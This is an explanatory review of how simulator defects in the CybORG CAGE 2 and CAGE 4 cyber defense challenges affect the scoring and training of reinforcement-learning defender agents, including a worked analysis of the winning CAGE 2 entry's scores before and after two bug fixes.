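# Simulator bugs and exploitable artifacts in cyber defense training environments

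## How a simulated network defense is scored and how an error enters the score

Autonomous cyber defense is a field of research on programs that protect a computer network without a person choosing each response. Such a program watches for signs of intrusion and responds by inspecting a machine, removing malicious software, or returning the machine to a clean state. Researchers train most of these programs by trial and error in simulators, since they cannot do so against live break-ins on a working network. The same simulators produce the scores used to rank defenders. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production that learned its responses this way. Because, as they note, the evidence for the approach comes almost entirely from simulators and small testbeds, simulator errors affect most of that evidence.

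The most widely used simulator is the open-source Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG). It treats a network as a state that changes in discrete steps. As *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) describes it, every action has preconditions and effects, and a scenario sets the machines, their connections, the available actions and how the reward is calculated. A working group of TTCP, a defense research arrangement among five English-speaking countries, runs public competitions on CybORG called the CAGE challenges. According to TTCP's *cage challenge* page, CAGE 1 ran from August 2021 to February 2022 and CAGE 2 from April to July 2022. A third challenge, about drones, followed, and CAGE 4 ran from February to May 2024.

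In reinforcement learning, the usual training method, the agent receives an observation at each step, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. A training program (the trainer) runs many thousands of episodes and adjusts the weights of a neural network to make actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. The resulting rule for picking actions is the policy. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, trained each defender for 75,000 episodes and repeated every training run 15 times, because runs with the same setup rarely produce the same policy. The reward is the trainer's only measure of how secure the network is.

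### One step of a CAGE 2 episode

CAGE 2 has a single defender protect a small factory network with three subnets. The user subnet has five user machines, the enterprise subnet has three servers, and the operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, which the factory depends on. Firewalls block direct access from the user machines to the operational subnet, so an attacker has to go through the enterprise servers. The attacker starts every episode with full control ("root access") of one user machine, and the defender can never remove it from that machine.

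The attacker finds the machines on a subnet, scans one for services, exploits a weakness to get in, and escalates its access to root. On the operational server, it can also use the Impact action to disrupt the service. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) presents a formal model, built from the source code, in which each machine is in one of five states: unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised, or under root control.

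Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, who write from the Australian defense laboratory behind the challenge, give the reward for one step as

reward = −0.1 × (h − 1) − s − r − 10 × i

Here h is the number of ordinary hosts under the attacker's root control, s is the number of servers under its root control, r is 1 if the defender used Restore, and i is 1 if the attacker carried out Impact on the operational server. The attacker always has root control of one ordinary host, which is included in h and subtracted by the −1 in the formula. Restore returns a machine to its clean initial state, and its one-point penalty represents the interruption to whoever was using the machine. The best possible score is zero.

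Suppose the attacker has root on User 1 and has just exploited the server Enterprise 1 but does not yet have root there. The defender receives 52 numbers, four for each of 13 machines. According to the developer guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, a repaired copy of CAGE 2, the four for Enterprise 1 are now 1, 0, 1, 1, the code for an exploit detected in the previous turn. Most exploits have a 95% chance of showing up in the observation. The defender's policy chooses from 145 actions. Suppose it picks Remove, which ends an intruder's ordinary access but not root access, and the attacker escalates in the same step. According to the guide, both sides choose based on the state before the step, and an escalation takes precedence over a Remove. The attacker therefore gets root on Enterprise 1, and the defender loses 0.1 points for User 1 and 1 point for Enterprise 1.

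If the policy had picked Restore, that action would have taken precedence over the escalation, and the defender would also have lost 1.1 points in that step, 0.1 for User 1 and 1 for the Restore. It would then have lost only 0.1 points a step until the attacker got back in, whereas after Remove it keeps losing 1.1 points a step.

The sources disagree about even these basic rules. Bates and colleagues write that the two sides take turns, but the guide describes it differently. The formula deducts 10 points for a step in which the attacker carries out Impact, whereas according to the guide, the deduction continues every step until the defender restores the server. Readers have to check the code to find out which is right.

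CAGE 2 uses two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, and a third that does nothing. B-line knows the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander doesn't know the layout and tries to take over every machine in a subnet before moving on. Episodes last 30, 50 or 100 steps, and the organizers ran 1,000 episodes for each pairing of attacker and length. A defender's score is its total reward per episode, averaged over all episodes. The top six entries in Kiely and colleagues' results lost roughly 11 to 14 points per 100-step episode against B-line and 16 to 21 against Meander. A single disruption of the operational server loses almost as many points as a defender loses in a whole good episode, so a defect that changes how often the attacker disrupts the server can shift scores by more than the differences between entries.

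CAGE 4 is larger in most respects. Under TTCP's published rules, five defenders each guard their own part of a military network. The number of machines changes from episode to episode, and actions take between one and five steps. The defenders lose points when simulated users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine, with penalties of up to 10 points in the zones that matter most at the time. Official scoring uses 100 episodes of 500 steps against one standard attacker. Scores run into the hundreds and cannot be compared with CAGE 2 scores. The two defenders whose code and weights are public, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have published scores of −193.68 and −129.53.

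### The layers between an event and a published number

An event in the simulated network passes through several pieces of software, often written by different people, before it affects a figure in a paper. Rice and colleagues divide the CAGE 4 software into CybORG, the material the challenge distributes on top of it (scenario, wrappers and scoring script), and the defender. A finer division helps in tracing errors, because how far an error's effects extend depends on where it is in the software.

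An error in the simulator affects every defender in both training and scoring. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reports several such errors in CAGE 2, including decoys that do not work as intended and compromises that go unpenalized. A wrapper is the code that translates between the simulator and an agent, for instance by converting the simulator's records into those 52 numbers. An error in a wrapper affects only the defenders that use it. The CAGE Challenge's *Training RLlib Agents* tutorial notes that CAGE 4 entrants may write their own wrappers. Two defenders in that competition may therefore receive different observations of the same network.

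The trainer affects the score only through the policy's weights. An error in the trainer can make the policy worse or impossible to reproduce, but the policy is still scored correctly. An error in the scoring script changes the score without changing the policy's behavior. Finally, a published table of correct scores can still mislead if one row comes from an older version of the simulator or a different attacker than the others.

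### Three effects and the tests for them

Some bugs make the task easier for every defender. If a bug stops an exploit from working, the network suffers fewer intrusions no matter who is defending it. The cleanest test for this effect is to score a defender with fixed, handwritten rules on both the faulty and the corrected code. Because this defender isn't trained, any drop in its score on the corrected code is due to the task becoming harder. A bug can also make the task harder, in which case the score rises when the bug is fixed.

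A trained defender can also come to depend on a defect, and detecting this takes two measurements. Rescoring the same weights on corrected code gives the total drop in score, which reflects both the harder task and the policy's poor fit to it. Retraining on the corrected code then shows how much of that drop a policy can recover.

Other defects leave the events in the network unchanged but alter what the score counts. To find these, someone has to go through the record of an episode step by step and compare what happened with what the script penalized; retraining is the wrong tool. Rice and colleagues report that they had to build their own recorder first, because the official CAGE 4 scoring script doesn't record rewards for individual steps.

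An invented example, much smaller than any CAGE network, shows how the numbers can differ. An attacker can reach one server through either of two user machines, A and B. It picks one at random at the start of a ten-step episode and uses only that one. It needs one step to exploit a machine and another to gain root. The penalties are the same as in CAGE 2, except that there is no operational server. Before the episode begins, the defender may place one decoy (a fake service on which an exploit fails) without penalty. After that, its only action is Restore, which returns the attacker to its starting point.

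A bug in the simulator makes the exploit always fail on machine A. A defender trained with this bug puts its decoy on B and does nothing else. The bug stops attacks through A and the decoy stops attacks through B, so the defender gets a perfect score of 0.

Suppose someone then fixes the bug and rescores the same weights. When the attacker comes through A, it has root there from step 2 to step 10, a penalty of 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, and root on the server from step 4 to step 10, a penalty of 7 × 1 = 7. The episode scores −7.9. Attacks through B still fail, so the average score is −3.95.

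Suppose retraining on the corrected code produces a defender that keeps the decoy on B and restores A in the step after each takeover. The attacker gains root on A at steps 2, 5 and 8, and the defender restores it at steps 3, 6 and 9. Each round subtracts 1.1 points (0.1 + 1), so the episode scores −3.3 and the average is −1.65.

| Defender (invented example) | Simulator | Attack through A | Attack through B | Average score |
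|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on faulty code | Faulty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same weights | Corrected | −7.9 | 0 | −3.95 |
| Retrained | Corrected | −3.3 | 0 | −1.65 |

Retraining recovers 2.30 of the 3.95 points that the original defender loses, so that part of the loss came from the policy's fit to the bug. The other 1.65 points are unavoidable in the corrected task, at least if retraining found the best policy available. A handwritten defender that used the same decoy and restored A in the same way would have scored 0 before the fix and −1.65 after it. It would have tied with the original defender on the faulty code despite being much better, so a defect of this sort can hide a difference in quality as well as inflate a score.

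By contrast, a scoring script that counted the penalty for every Restore twice would lower the retrained defender's average score from −1.65 to −3.15 without changing any machine's state at any step.

Real cases are harder to interpret, mostly because retraining is noisy. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its own trainer, changing only the random seed, the results differed by up to 126.7 points. A single retrained defender that scores worse on corrected code may just be an unlucky run. The type of test also matters. After two bug fixes to CAGE 2, Bates and colleagues trained the winning method on both the old and the fixed code. That comparison helps show how hard each version is for that method, but it doesn't show what the original weights would have scored on the repaired simulator.

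A score cannot distinguish a defender that exploits the bug from one whose training was merely distorted by it. The defender in the example neglects machine A because nothing ever happened there during training, and it would be odd to call that exploitation. Suppose instead that the defender could block the way to B, and had learned to do so because every attacker would then get stuck on A. This defender would be exploiting the bug, and it too would lose points on rescoring. Telling the two cases apart requires inspecting the defender's behavior. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an inspection is feasible by simplifying the states and actions of two CAGE 2 entries and following the important events through each episode.

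The organizers of CAGE 4 clearly thought the second kind of defender possible, since TTCP's rules allow the removal of any agent that gains an unfair advantage by exploiting some mechanism. Bates and colleagues mention unorthodox strategies in CAGE 1 "that took advantage of the implementation bugs", but only in passing, while speculating about why a training technique that had helped in earlier work did not help in theirs. They describe no such strategy, so their remark is thin evidence for a phenomenon that sounds plausible.

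### Defects, simplifications and badly chosen rewards

A simulator always differs from a real network, and most of the differences are deliberate. In CAGE 2, an attacker that has exploited a machine always gains root on it unless the defender intervenes first. Real attackers sometimes fail at this step, but the rule is a simplification because the designers chose it and described it. A defect is code that does something its designers didn't intend. Both are artifacts, meaning that they affect scores but correspond to nothing in a real network, and training can fit a policy to either. A defect needs to be corrected, while a simplification can remain as long as readers know about it.

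It is not always easy to tell whether a simulator's behavior is intended. The Alan Turing Institute's guide notes that Remove fails against certain exploits on certain machines, and its authors could not decide whether this was a bug or a feature. CAGE 4 discards actions that arrive at the wrong moment. This can look like a bug to those who lose points by it, but its maintainers say it is intentional.

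A badly chosen reward is a separate problem that fixing bugs would not solve, because the code does what its designers intended. CAGE 2 deducts 1 point for each Restore action and 0.1 points per step for a compromised user machine. With fewer than ten steps left, restoring a user machine loses more points than it can save in penalties on that machine, so a defender that leaves the intruder in place may be playing correctly.

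The choice of reward can affect training more than many bugs do. Bates and colleagues divided every penalty by ten during training and kept the original penalties for scoring. They changed nothing else in the simulator, and the average score over 100 steps against Meander fell from −17.0 to −43.7.

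## Faulty actions, observations and rewards in the CAGE 2 simulator

Emerson and colleagues published the main list of errors in CAGE 2 in October 2024, together with a repaired copy of the simulator. They sort the most notable errors into three groups: actions that do not work as intended, compromises that carry no penalty, and compromises that the defender cannot see. They think many of the errors probably influenced the strategies of trained defenders, but they do not give scores from before and after fixing any single error. What a defender gains or loses from each error therefore mostly has to be inferred from the simulator's rules.

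Two of the three faulty actions they name involve decoys. How much these errors matter depends on how the scripted attackers choose an exploit.

### How the attackers choose an exploit

CybORG gives each of the attackers' eight exploits a fixed number. An attacker uses these numbers to choose among the exploits that seem to fit the services on a machine, and each decoy adds one more exploit to the options. The appendix to the paper by Emerson and colleagues lists the numbers and the matching decoys.

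| Number | Exploit | Decoys that attract it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | FTP Directory Traversal | Femitter, Vsftpd |
| 6 | Haraka RCE | HarakaSMTP |
| 5 | SQL Injection | none |
| 4 | HTTPS RFI | Tomcat |
| 3 | HTTP RFI | Apache |
| 2 | EternalBlue | Smss |
| 1 | BlueKeep | Svchost |
| 0.1 | SSH brute force | SSHD |

The decoys imitate file-transfer (FTP) servers (Femitter and Vsftpd), a mail server (Haraka) and web servers (Apache and Tomcat). In the formal model by Hammar and colleagues, an exploit can succeed only if the matching decoy is not running on the target. A decoy leaves the machine's real services as vulnerable as before, so it helps only if the attacker prefers the exploit that matches it to all the exploits that would work.

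It is unclear whether the attacker prefers high or low numbers. The Alan Turing Institute's guide states that a lower number means a higher priority, but the appendix tables make this hard to believe. They list which exploits work on each machine and which decoys the defender can place there, so readers can check where a decoy would come first under either interpretation.

| Machine | Numbers of working exploits | Numbers of available decoys | Can a decoy come first if high numbers win? | If low numbers win? |
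|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 7, 0.1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | No | No |
| User 2 | 2, 1 | 7, 4, 3, 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| User 3 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 7, 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| User 4 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 7 | Yes | No |
| Enterprise 0 | 0.1 | 7, 6, 4, 3 | Yes | No |
| Enterprise 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.1 | 7 | Yes | No |
| Enterprise 2 | 0.1 | 7 | Yes | No |
| Operational server and the three operational hosts | 0.1 | 7, 6, 4, 3 | Yes | No |

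High numbers probably win, and the guide's sentence to the contrary is probably a slip. If low numbers won, no decoy could protect a server, and the only useful decoy in the game would be a fake SSH service on two user machines. That does not fit the success of decoys in recorded episodes, or the winning team's use of a special rule for placing them. Anyone who relies on the order can check it in ExploitRemoteService.py, which holds the numbers.

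Enterprise 1 is a Windows server with web, file-sharing, remote-desktop and SSH services. Without a decoy, the attacker's first choice is HTTPS RFI (number 4), which makes a web server load hostile code. The only decoy available for this machine is Femitter, which looks like an FTP server. Once the attacker finds it, the first choice becomes FTP Directory Traversal (number 7), which fails. The server still has five real weaknesses, but an attacker that keeps following the table never tries them.

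The decoy also has to be in place before the step in which the attacker exploits the machine. According to the Alan Turing Institute's guide, if both happen in the same step, the exploit takes precedence. The defender always sees a scan, but can respond only in the following step. If the attacker exploits the machine in that step, a decoy placed in response to the scan is too late. Meander gives more warning because it scans all the machines it can before it exploits any.

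### Errors in the defender's actions

Emerson and colleagues report that the simulator identifies the Vsftpd decoy as an Apache decoy. They do not explain whether the attacker also sees it as Apache. If only a label in the records is wrong, the error makes agents harder to debug but has little effect on play. If the attacker sees an Apache server, the decoy's number drops from 7 to 3.

The lower number would hardly matter on Enterprise 0 and in the operational subnet, where the only working exploit is SSH brute force, with number 0.1, and an Apache decoy still comes before it. A defender that placed both decoys on the same machine would waste a step, since the second would add nothing. The lower number would matter on User 4, where Vsftpd is the only available decoy and the machine runs a real mail server whose exploit has number 6. A true Vsftpd decoy would come before that exploit, but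 one that passes for Apache would not, so the attacker would go straight for the mail server. The same holds for User 3, where the other available decoy has number 0.1. If this error reaches the attacker, it therefore makes the task slightly harder, and a trained defender would presumably learn to stop wasting steps on decoys for those two machines.

The mislabeled decoy also seems to be missing from the documentation. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) notes in a footnote that the code contains eight decoys but the documentation lists seven. Bates and colleagues list seven decoys, without Vsftpd, though they count nine elsewhere in the same paper. The defender's total of 145 actions supports the count of eight. Eight decoys plus Analyse, Remove and Restore for each of 13 machines make 143 actions, and Sleep and Monitor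 are the other two.

Conversely, the Femitter decoy cannot be removed from a machine. In the model by Hammar and colleagues, Restore is the only defender action that removes decoys, and it clears all of them from the machine it is used on. The error therefore probably means that Femitter survives a Restore. That would help the defender, especially on Enterprise 1 and Enterprise 2, where Femitter is the only decoy available.

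The simulator's rules give an idea of how much it could help. Suppose the attacker exploits Enterprise 1 in the same step that the defender places the decoy there. The exploit takes precedence, so the attacker gets in. In the next step, the attacker tries to escalate, and the defender stops it with a Restore but loses 1 point. In Hammar and colleagues' model, a restored machine still counts as scanned, so the attacker can exploit it again immediately.

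In a correct simulator, the Restore also deletes the decoy. The defender can place it again in the third step, but the new exploit takes precedence over it, and the defender needs another Restore in the fourth step. If the attacker keeps retrying without a pause, the defender loses 1 point every two steps. Over twenty steps it loses 10 points, nearly as many as the best entries lost to B-line in a whole 100-step episode. In the faulty simulator, the decoy is still running after the first Restore, so the exploit in the third step fails and the defender loses only 1 point in total.

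This is close to the most a defender could gain from the error. The scripted attackers may well lose a step or two after a Restore, and the defender could use that time to put the decoy back. The gain from the error would then be one saved step per Restore. But a defender trained with the error has no reason to learn to replace the decoy. On corrected code, the same policy would leave the server open after every Restore, and its score would fall further than that of a defender that had learned the intended rules. This would be a clear case of a policy that depends on a defect, but nobody seems to have looked for it.

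In the third faulty action in the catalogue, the attacker cannot exploit certain machines with techniques that are supposed to work on them. Emerson and colleagues do not name the machines in the paper. A fix in August 2022 addressed one such failure, on User 3 and User 4. Enterprise 2 may be another case. It has the same open ports and runs the same programs as Enterprise 1, yet the paper's appendix lists five working exploits for Enterprise 1 and only SSH brute force for Enterprise 2.

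If that entry is accurate, Enterprise 2, the last server the attacker must go through to reach the operational server, would be much easier to defend than its list of services suggests. SSH brute force always shows up in the defender's observation, according to the Alan Turing Institute's guide, and the SSH service on Enterprise 2 runs under an ordinary account, so Remove should be enough to evict the intruder. However, the table may just omit four exploits by mistake.

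Such lists can also include exploits that should not work. The appendix lists BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows remote-desktop service, among the exploits for User 3 and User 4, but gives Linux as the operating system of both. If BlueKeep fails on these machines, the error is in the list rather than the simulator.

When an exploit wrongly fails, every defender benefits, and a trained defender can also protect other machines during the steps it would have needed for that one.

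The Alan Turing Institute's guide also reports that the simulator always marked Remove as successful, even when the intruder was still there. The repaired copy fixes this error. Remove fails whenever the exploited service runs as "root" or "SYSTEM", the most privileged accounts on Linux and Windows. According to the guide's tables, the only real service on Enterprise 0 and all four operational machines runs as root, so Remove never works there.

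The 52-number observation doesn't reveal the error either, because its code for Remove only shows that the defender used the action. A handwritten defender that relied on the report would leave the intruder on the machine. A trained defender can learn from the penalties that follow to use Restore on those machines instead, so the error probably lengthens its training more than it lowers its score.

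### Missing penalties

The reward is supposed to depend on which machines the attacker has taken over, but Emerson and colleagues found that only specific types of exploit, which they do not name, reliably trigger the penalty. This may partly reflect the intended rule, because the formula that Kiely and colleagues give penalizes only root control. An exploit that gives the attacker root directly should trigger the penalty immediately, whereas one that gives ordinary access should not trigger it until the attacker escalates. The rewards after each exploit would therefore look inconsistent even in a correct simulator. The Alan Turing Institute's guide describes the penalty as applying to "exploited" hosts, a term that does not distinguish root from ordinary access.

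The consequences are more serious if the penalty is also missing for some machines under root control. A defender should lose 50 points if an intruder holds Enterprise 0 for 50 steps. Without the penalty it loses none, and evicting the intruder with Restore scores 1 point worse than leaving it alone. Training would favor leaving it alone, at least until the intruder gets close enough to the operational server that the defender risks the 10-point penalty for Impact.

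A missing penalty gives a compromised network a good score, and retraining on the same code widens the gap between the score and the network's actual security. A separate count of the machines where the attacker has root access would reveal this gap, but Emerson and colleagues do not report one.

### Unseen compromises

CAGE 2 is designed to detect most types of exploit 95% of the time. Emerson and colleagues found a significantly lower detection rate on certain machines, but they do not name the machines or give the rate.

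This error can only hurt a defender that waits for an alarm, since an unseen intruder has time to gain root and keep it. The defender can instead use Analyse, which always reveals an exploited machine and loses no points but takes a turn, or restore a machine on suspicion. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an unseen intruder has root on a server with ten steps left. Doing nothing loses 2.5 points on average and a Restore loses 1, so the defender should restore the server. On a user machine, the same suspicion would not justify the penalty for restoring.

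Decoys avoid the problem of an unreliable alarm even more easily, because they stop the exploit without the defender having to detect anything. The unreliable alarm therefore makes decoys more attractive than they would be in a correct simulator. Someone studying only the resulting policy would see that it uses decoys heavily and might mistake this effect of the bug for an insight about network defense.

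### The winning entry's rule for placing decoys

A team at Cardiff University won CAGE 2. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review by Vyas, Hannay, Bolton and Burnap, describes the team's entry as a hierarchical version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. The review compares the entry to the winner of CAGE 1, in which a controller first identified which attacker it faced and then acted accordingly. The Cardiff team added greedy decoy selection, which always takes the best decoy available for the machine.

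According to Bates and colleagues, who later retrained this entry, the team needed the rule because plain PPO was bad at matching decoys to machines. It would place the same decoy twice, or choose one when a more effective one was available. The final version replaced the separate decoy actions with a single action that picks the most effective decoy for each machine, so the neural network no longer has to learn which decoy to use.

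The appendix tables suggest how much this simplifies training. Of the 145 actions, 104 place a decoy (eight decoys on each of 13 machines). Only 33 of these combinations are possible on the machines that the defender can act on, so roughly two thirds of the decoy actions never achieve anything. Many of the rest achieve nothing once the decoy is running. Hammar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a planning method that leaves out actions that cannot improve the score. The actions it identified include starting a decoy that is already running and placing one on a machine that the attacker probably already controls.

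Writing such a rule requires knowing which decoys the attackers fall for, either from the source code or by trial and error. This is legitimate, since the code was public. Emerson and colleagues use the same knowledge in MiniCAGE, their fast reimplementation of CAGE 2, where one action per machine places the strongest decoy by default. But the rule is tailored to a fixed table of numbers in the attackers' code, so it gives the defender information about its opponent that no real defender would have.

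The rule may also have brought the simulator's errors into the winning policy. According to the numbers in the appendix, the strongest decoy on ten of the 11 machines where the defender can place one is Femitter or Vsftpd, the two decoys that Emerson and colleagues found to be faulty. A team that followed these numbers would have relied on an irremovable decoy on three machines and a mislabeled one on seven. A team that worked by trial and error might have noticed that Vsftpd performed no better than Apache and put the mail decoy first on Enterprise 0. Either way, the team would have written the consequences of the errors into the rule, probably without knowing that the simulator was faulty, so the policy would not have had to learn them.

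### What two leading defenders did in recorded episodes

Claypoole and colleagues ran two CAGE 2 entries with public code against the scripted attackers. They used their simplified episode records to measure how long each defender took to clear a machine after the attacker got in, and to count how often each type of action changed the network's state.

The defenders generally cleared a machine within one or two steps of a successful exploit. This is about as fast as the rules allow, since the defender only sees the exploit one step later, and it would be good practice in any network. But some important actions were ineffective 40% to 99% of the time. Decoys were much more effective, blocking up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access directly.

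An action can change nothing for several harmless reasons, so the 99% figure is not necessarily evidence of broken code. The defender may have cleaned a machine that was already clean, placed a decoy that was already running, or acted in the same step as an attacker's action that took precedence. An action without effect usually carries no penalty, so training does little to discourage it. Defects could still cause some of the wasted actions. For instance, Remove fails against intruders with root privileges, and a simulator that reports success anyway gives the defender little reason to stop using it. Counting ineffective actions does not separate these causes, but running the same two policies on the repaired simulator would show how many come from the original simulator's errors.

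The highest figure reported, 94%, refers only to exploits that give privileged access directly. Decoys are most useful against these intrusions because Remove does not work on them and Restore carries a one-point penalty, so the defenders' use of decoys here is sound play under the rules of CAGE 2.

Whether relying on decoys would be sound elsewhere depends on the attacker's fixed order of preference. If the attacker instead chose at random among the exploits that seem to fit a machine, the decoy on Enterprise 1, which has five real weaknesses and room for one decoy, would stop one attempt in six. On Enterprise 0, which has one real weakness and room for four decoys, a full set would stop four in five. A patient intruder would eventually get into either machine, because it would learn from each failure which service to avoid. The scripted attackers follow the table instead. This is a simplification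 rather than a defect, and it probably accounts for more of the 94% than any of the errors in the catalogue.

CAGE 2 also makes decoys unrealistically easy to use. Each takes a single step to set up and carries no point penalty, and Restore is the only defender action that does carry one. Security teams that use decoys in real networks have to install them, maintain them and make them convincing. A policy that learns to put decoys everywhere is responding correctly to CAGE 2's rewards, which don't account for that work.

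There is some evidence that no single simulator error explains the good scores. Kiely and colleagues found that the CAGE 2 entries used diverse strategies, which differed even between entries trained with the same type of algorithm and changed with the attacker. If one bug had raised scores a lot, more of the entries would presumably have converged on exploiting it. This argument is not strong, since defenders with quite different strategies could all have benefited from the same decoys.

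Hammar and colleagues prove that their planning method converges to an optimal strategy, but their model follows the simulator's code so closely that it includes a dependency they call unintuitive. The proof therefore applies only to this model, including any errors carried over from the simulator.

Claypoole and colleagues themselves have reservations about the realism of CAGE 2 and credit CAGE 4 with addressing some of them. CAGE 4's changing network makes the decoy shortcut harder to write down in advance, because a fixed list of the best decoy for each machine would no longer fit.

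## The winning CAGE 2 agent before and after two bug fixes

The Cardiff team's winning CAGE 2 entry has scores from before and after two bug fixes. In August 2022, after the July 18 deadline, the organizers fixed two errors in the code that every entrant had trained on. One error made an exploit fail on User 3 and User 4. Because of the other, the first observation of each episode showed that the attacker had already scanned every machine.

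Bates and colleagues ran into the consequences while preparing their experiments on rewards. They wanted a strong defender as a baseline, so they took the winner's method and trained it on the newest code, dated August 19, 2022. They could not reproduce its published scores. They then went back to the version used in the competition, trained the same method there, and report that the published scores came back. Their table compares the two versions:

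| Attacker | Steps | Competition version | Fixed version, retrained (spread) | Change in points | Relative change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 30 | −3.47 | −4.232 (2.247) | −0.762 | +22.0% |
| B-line | 50 | −6.41 | −7.596 (3.190) | −1.186 | +18.5% |
| B-line | 100 | −13.76 | −15.993 (5.491) | −2.233 | +16.2% |
| Meander | 30 | −5.64 | −5.624 (1.345) | +0.016 | −0.3% |
| Meander | 50 | −8.69 | −8.894 (2.224) | −0.204 | +2.3% |
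| Meander | 100 | −16.6 | −16.996 (4.285) | −0.396 | +2.4% |

On the fixed code, the method loses roughly a fifth more points against B-line but does about as well as before against Meander. This is the clearest measured link between a simulator defect and a leading score in CAGE 2, though the evidence is incomplete.

The competition scores in the table come from the organizers' results page, which gave no spreads. Bates and colleagues say that retraining on the old code reproduced these scores, but they do not report the scores they got or how many times they ran it, so readers cannot check this from the paper.

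### Could the difference be chance?

A defender's total score varies between episodes because alarms, exploits and some of the attackers' choices are random. The average over many episodes varies much less. If the reported spread of 5.491 is the standard deviation between single episodes, and the average covers 1,000 episodes, the standard error of the retrained score is 5.491/√1000, or about 0.174 points.

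The missing standard error for the competition score can be estimated from Kiely and colleagues, who list an entry whose averages match the winner's in all six settings. Its 95% confidence interval against B-line at 100 steps is −14.01 to −13.51, which implies a standard error of about 0.128. The two scores' errors combine to √(0.174² + 0.128²), or about 0.216, so the gap of 2.233 points is about ten times its standard error. The Meander gap at 100 steps is about twice its standard error, so it could be a small real loss or chance.

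All this depends on whether the spread is between episodes or between the 15 models that Bates and colleagues trained, which they do not say. If 5.491 were the standard deviation of the 15 models' average scores, the standard error would be 5.491/√15, or 1.42 points. The gap would then be about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

The second reading is hard to believe, however. The interval from Kiely and colleagues implies that the winning entry's scores have a standard deviation of about 4 points between single episodes, which is enough to produce a spread of this size. Bates and colleagues also trained the method on the fixed code with five altered reward schemes, again 15 times each. Including the unaltered scheme, the six averages against B-line at 100 steps range from −15.457 to −16.132, a difference of 0.7 points. Averages with a standard error of 1.42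 would normally differ much more.

Bad luck in training is also an unlikely explanation, because even the best of those six averages is 1.7 points worse than the competition score. But they are averages over 15 models, whereas the competition score belongs to a single entry, and a team that trains several models will submit the best one. The results of retraining on the old code should settle this, but the figures are not available.

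A precise evaluation of one trained model does not measure how much scores vary between training runs. In CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues got an interval about 22.5 points wide for the published KEEP weights when only the policy's random choices varied. The spread between retrained versions of KEEP was far wider. CAGE 2 is a smaller and apparently steadier task, but the score of any single retrained model there may also reflect luck in training.

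The set-ups also differ, because the winning entry had to handle whichever attacker it met, while Bates and colleagues appear to have trained a separate model for each attacker. Their models had the easier task, so this difference is more likely to make the loss look smaller than to cause it.

### Which of the two fixes mattered?

The organizers released both fixes in the newer version, and nobody has published scores with only one of them applied. The growth of the gap between the scores before and after the fixes is only a hint of their separate effects. Against B-line, the gap is 0.76 points at 30 steps, 1.19 at 50 and 2.23 at 100, or about 0.025 points per step over the first 30 steps and about 0.021 per step after that.

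A wrong first observation should matter mostly in the opening moves, after which the gap would stay roughly level. An exploit that fails on two machines matters every time the attacker tries it. The gap's steady growth therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the exploit is the main cause. The wrong observation could also have lasting effects if the attacker gains root on a machine early and keeps it, or if the defender remembers the false scans throughout the episode.

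The false scans may not have misled a trained defender. They appeared at the start of every episode, so they carried no information about the attacker, and training would have taught the defender to respond with whatever opening worked best. The scans could have helped a little by marking the first step, which a policy that sees only the current observation cannot otherwise distinguish from a later quiet step.

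The Meander scores are harder to explain by the exploit. Since Meander works through a whole subnet at a time, a failing exploit on two user machines should slow it more than it slows B-line. Bates and colleagues note the difference between the attackers but don't explain it. A good defender may already have kept Meander busy among the user machines for most of an episode, so two more vulnerable machines changed little. B-line needs only one way through, and opening two more may have made it noticeably faster. Testing this would require counting how often each attacker got past User 3 and User 4 in both versions.

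### A harder task or a dependent policy?

Bates and colleagues conclude that the changes to the simulator affected the agent's performance, and their evidence supports that. It does not support the stronger claim that the winning agent had learned to take advantage of a bug. Four scores would be needed to tell, and only two are available (here for B-line at 100 steps):

| | Scored on the competition version | Scored on the fixed version |
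|---|---|---|
| Trained on the competition version | −13.76 | not reported |
| Trained on the fixed version | not reported | −15.993 |

Rescoring the winner's original weights on the fixed code (the upper right cell) tests whether the policy depended on the bug. A score of about −16 would mean that the harder task caused the whole loss, while a score of, for example, −25 would mean that the policy depended heavily on the faulty version.

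The lower left cell, the score on the old code for a policy trained on the fixed code, would also help. If that score is about −13.8, the old task was simply easier and no special adaptation was needed. If it stays near −16, the winning policy must have learned something that worked only in the faulty simulator.

The known facts fit both accounts, and neither requires the policy to have sought out the bug.

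### What happens to the ranking?

In the organizers' results, the winner's six averages against B-line and Meander add up to a loss of 54.6 points, compared with 56.9 for the second entry and 58.7 for the sixth. Replacing the winner's original scores with those of the retrained agent increases its total loss to 59.3, which would put it behind all five of its closest rivals.

That comparison is unfair to the winner, because its rivals also trained and competed on the faulty code. The Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian laboratory behind the challenge, counts 20 submissions to CAGE 2, and Bates and colleagues retrained only one. The others might have lost more or fewer points, so the effect on the ranking is unknown.

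The fixes may not affect all entries equally. Kiely and colleagues found that the winner used far fewer decoys than the second and third entries and relied more on Analyse and Remove, clearing out intruders before they could gain root. Such a defender benefits directly when an exploit fails, because it has fewer intruders to find and clear. A defender that had already stopped the same exploit with a decoy would gain less from the bug and lose less when the organizers fixed it. This is an inference from the overall mix of actions, which doesn't show what any entry did on User 3 or User 4.

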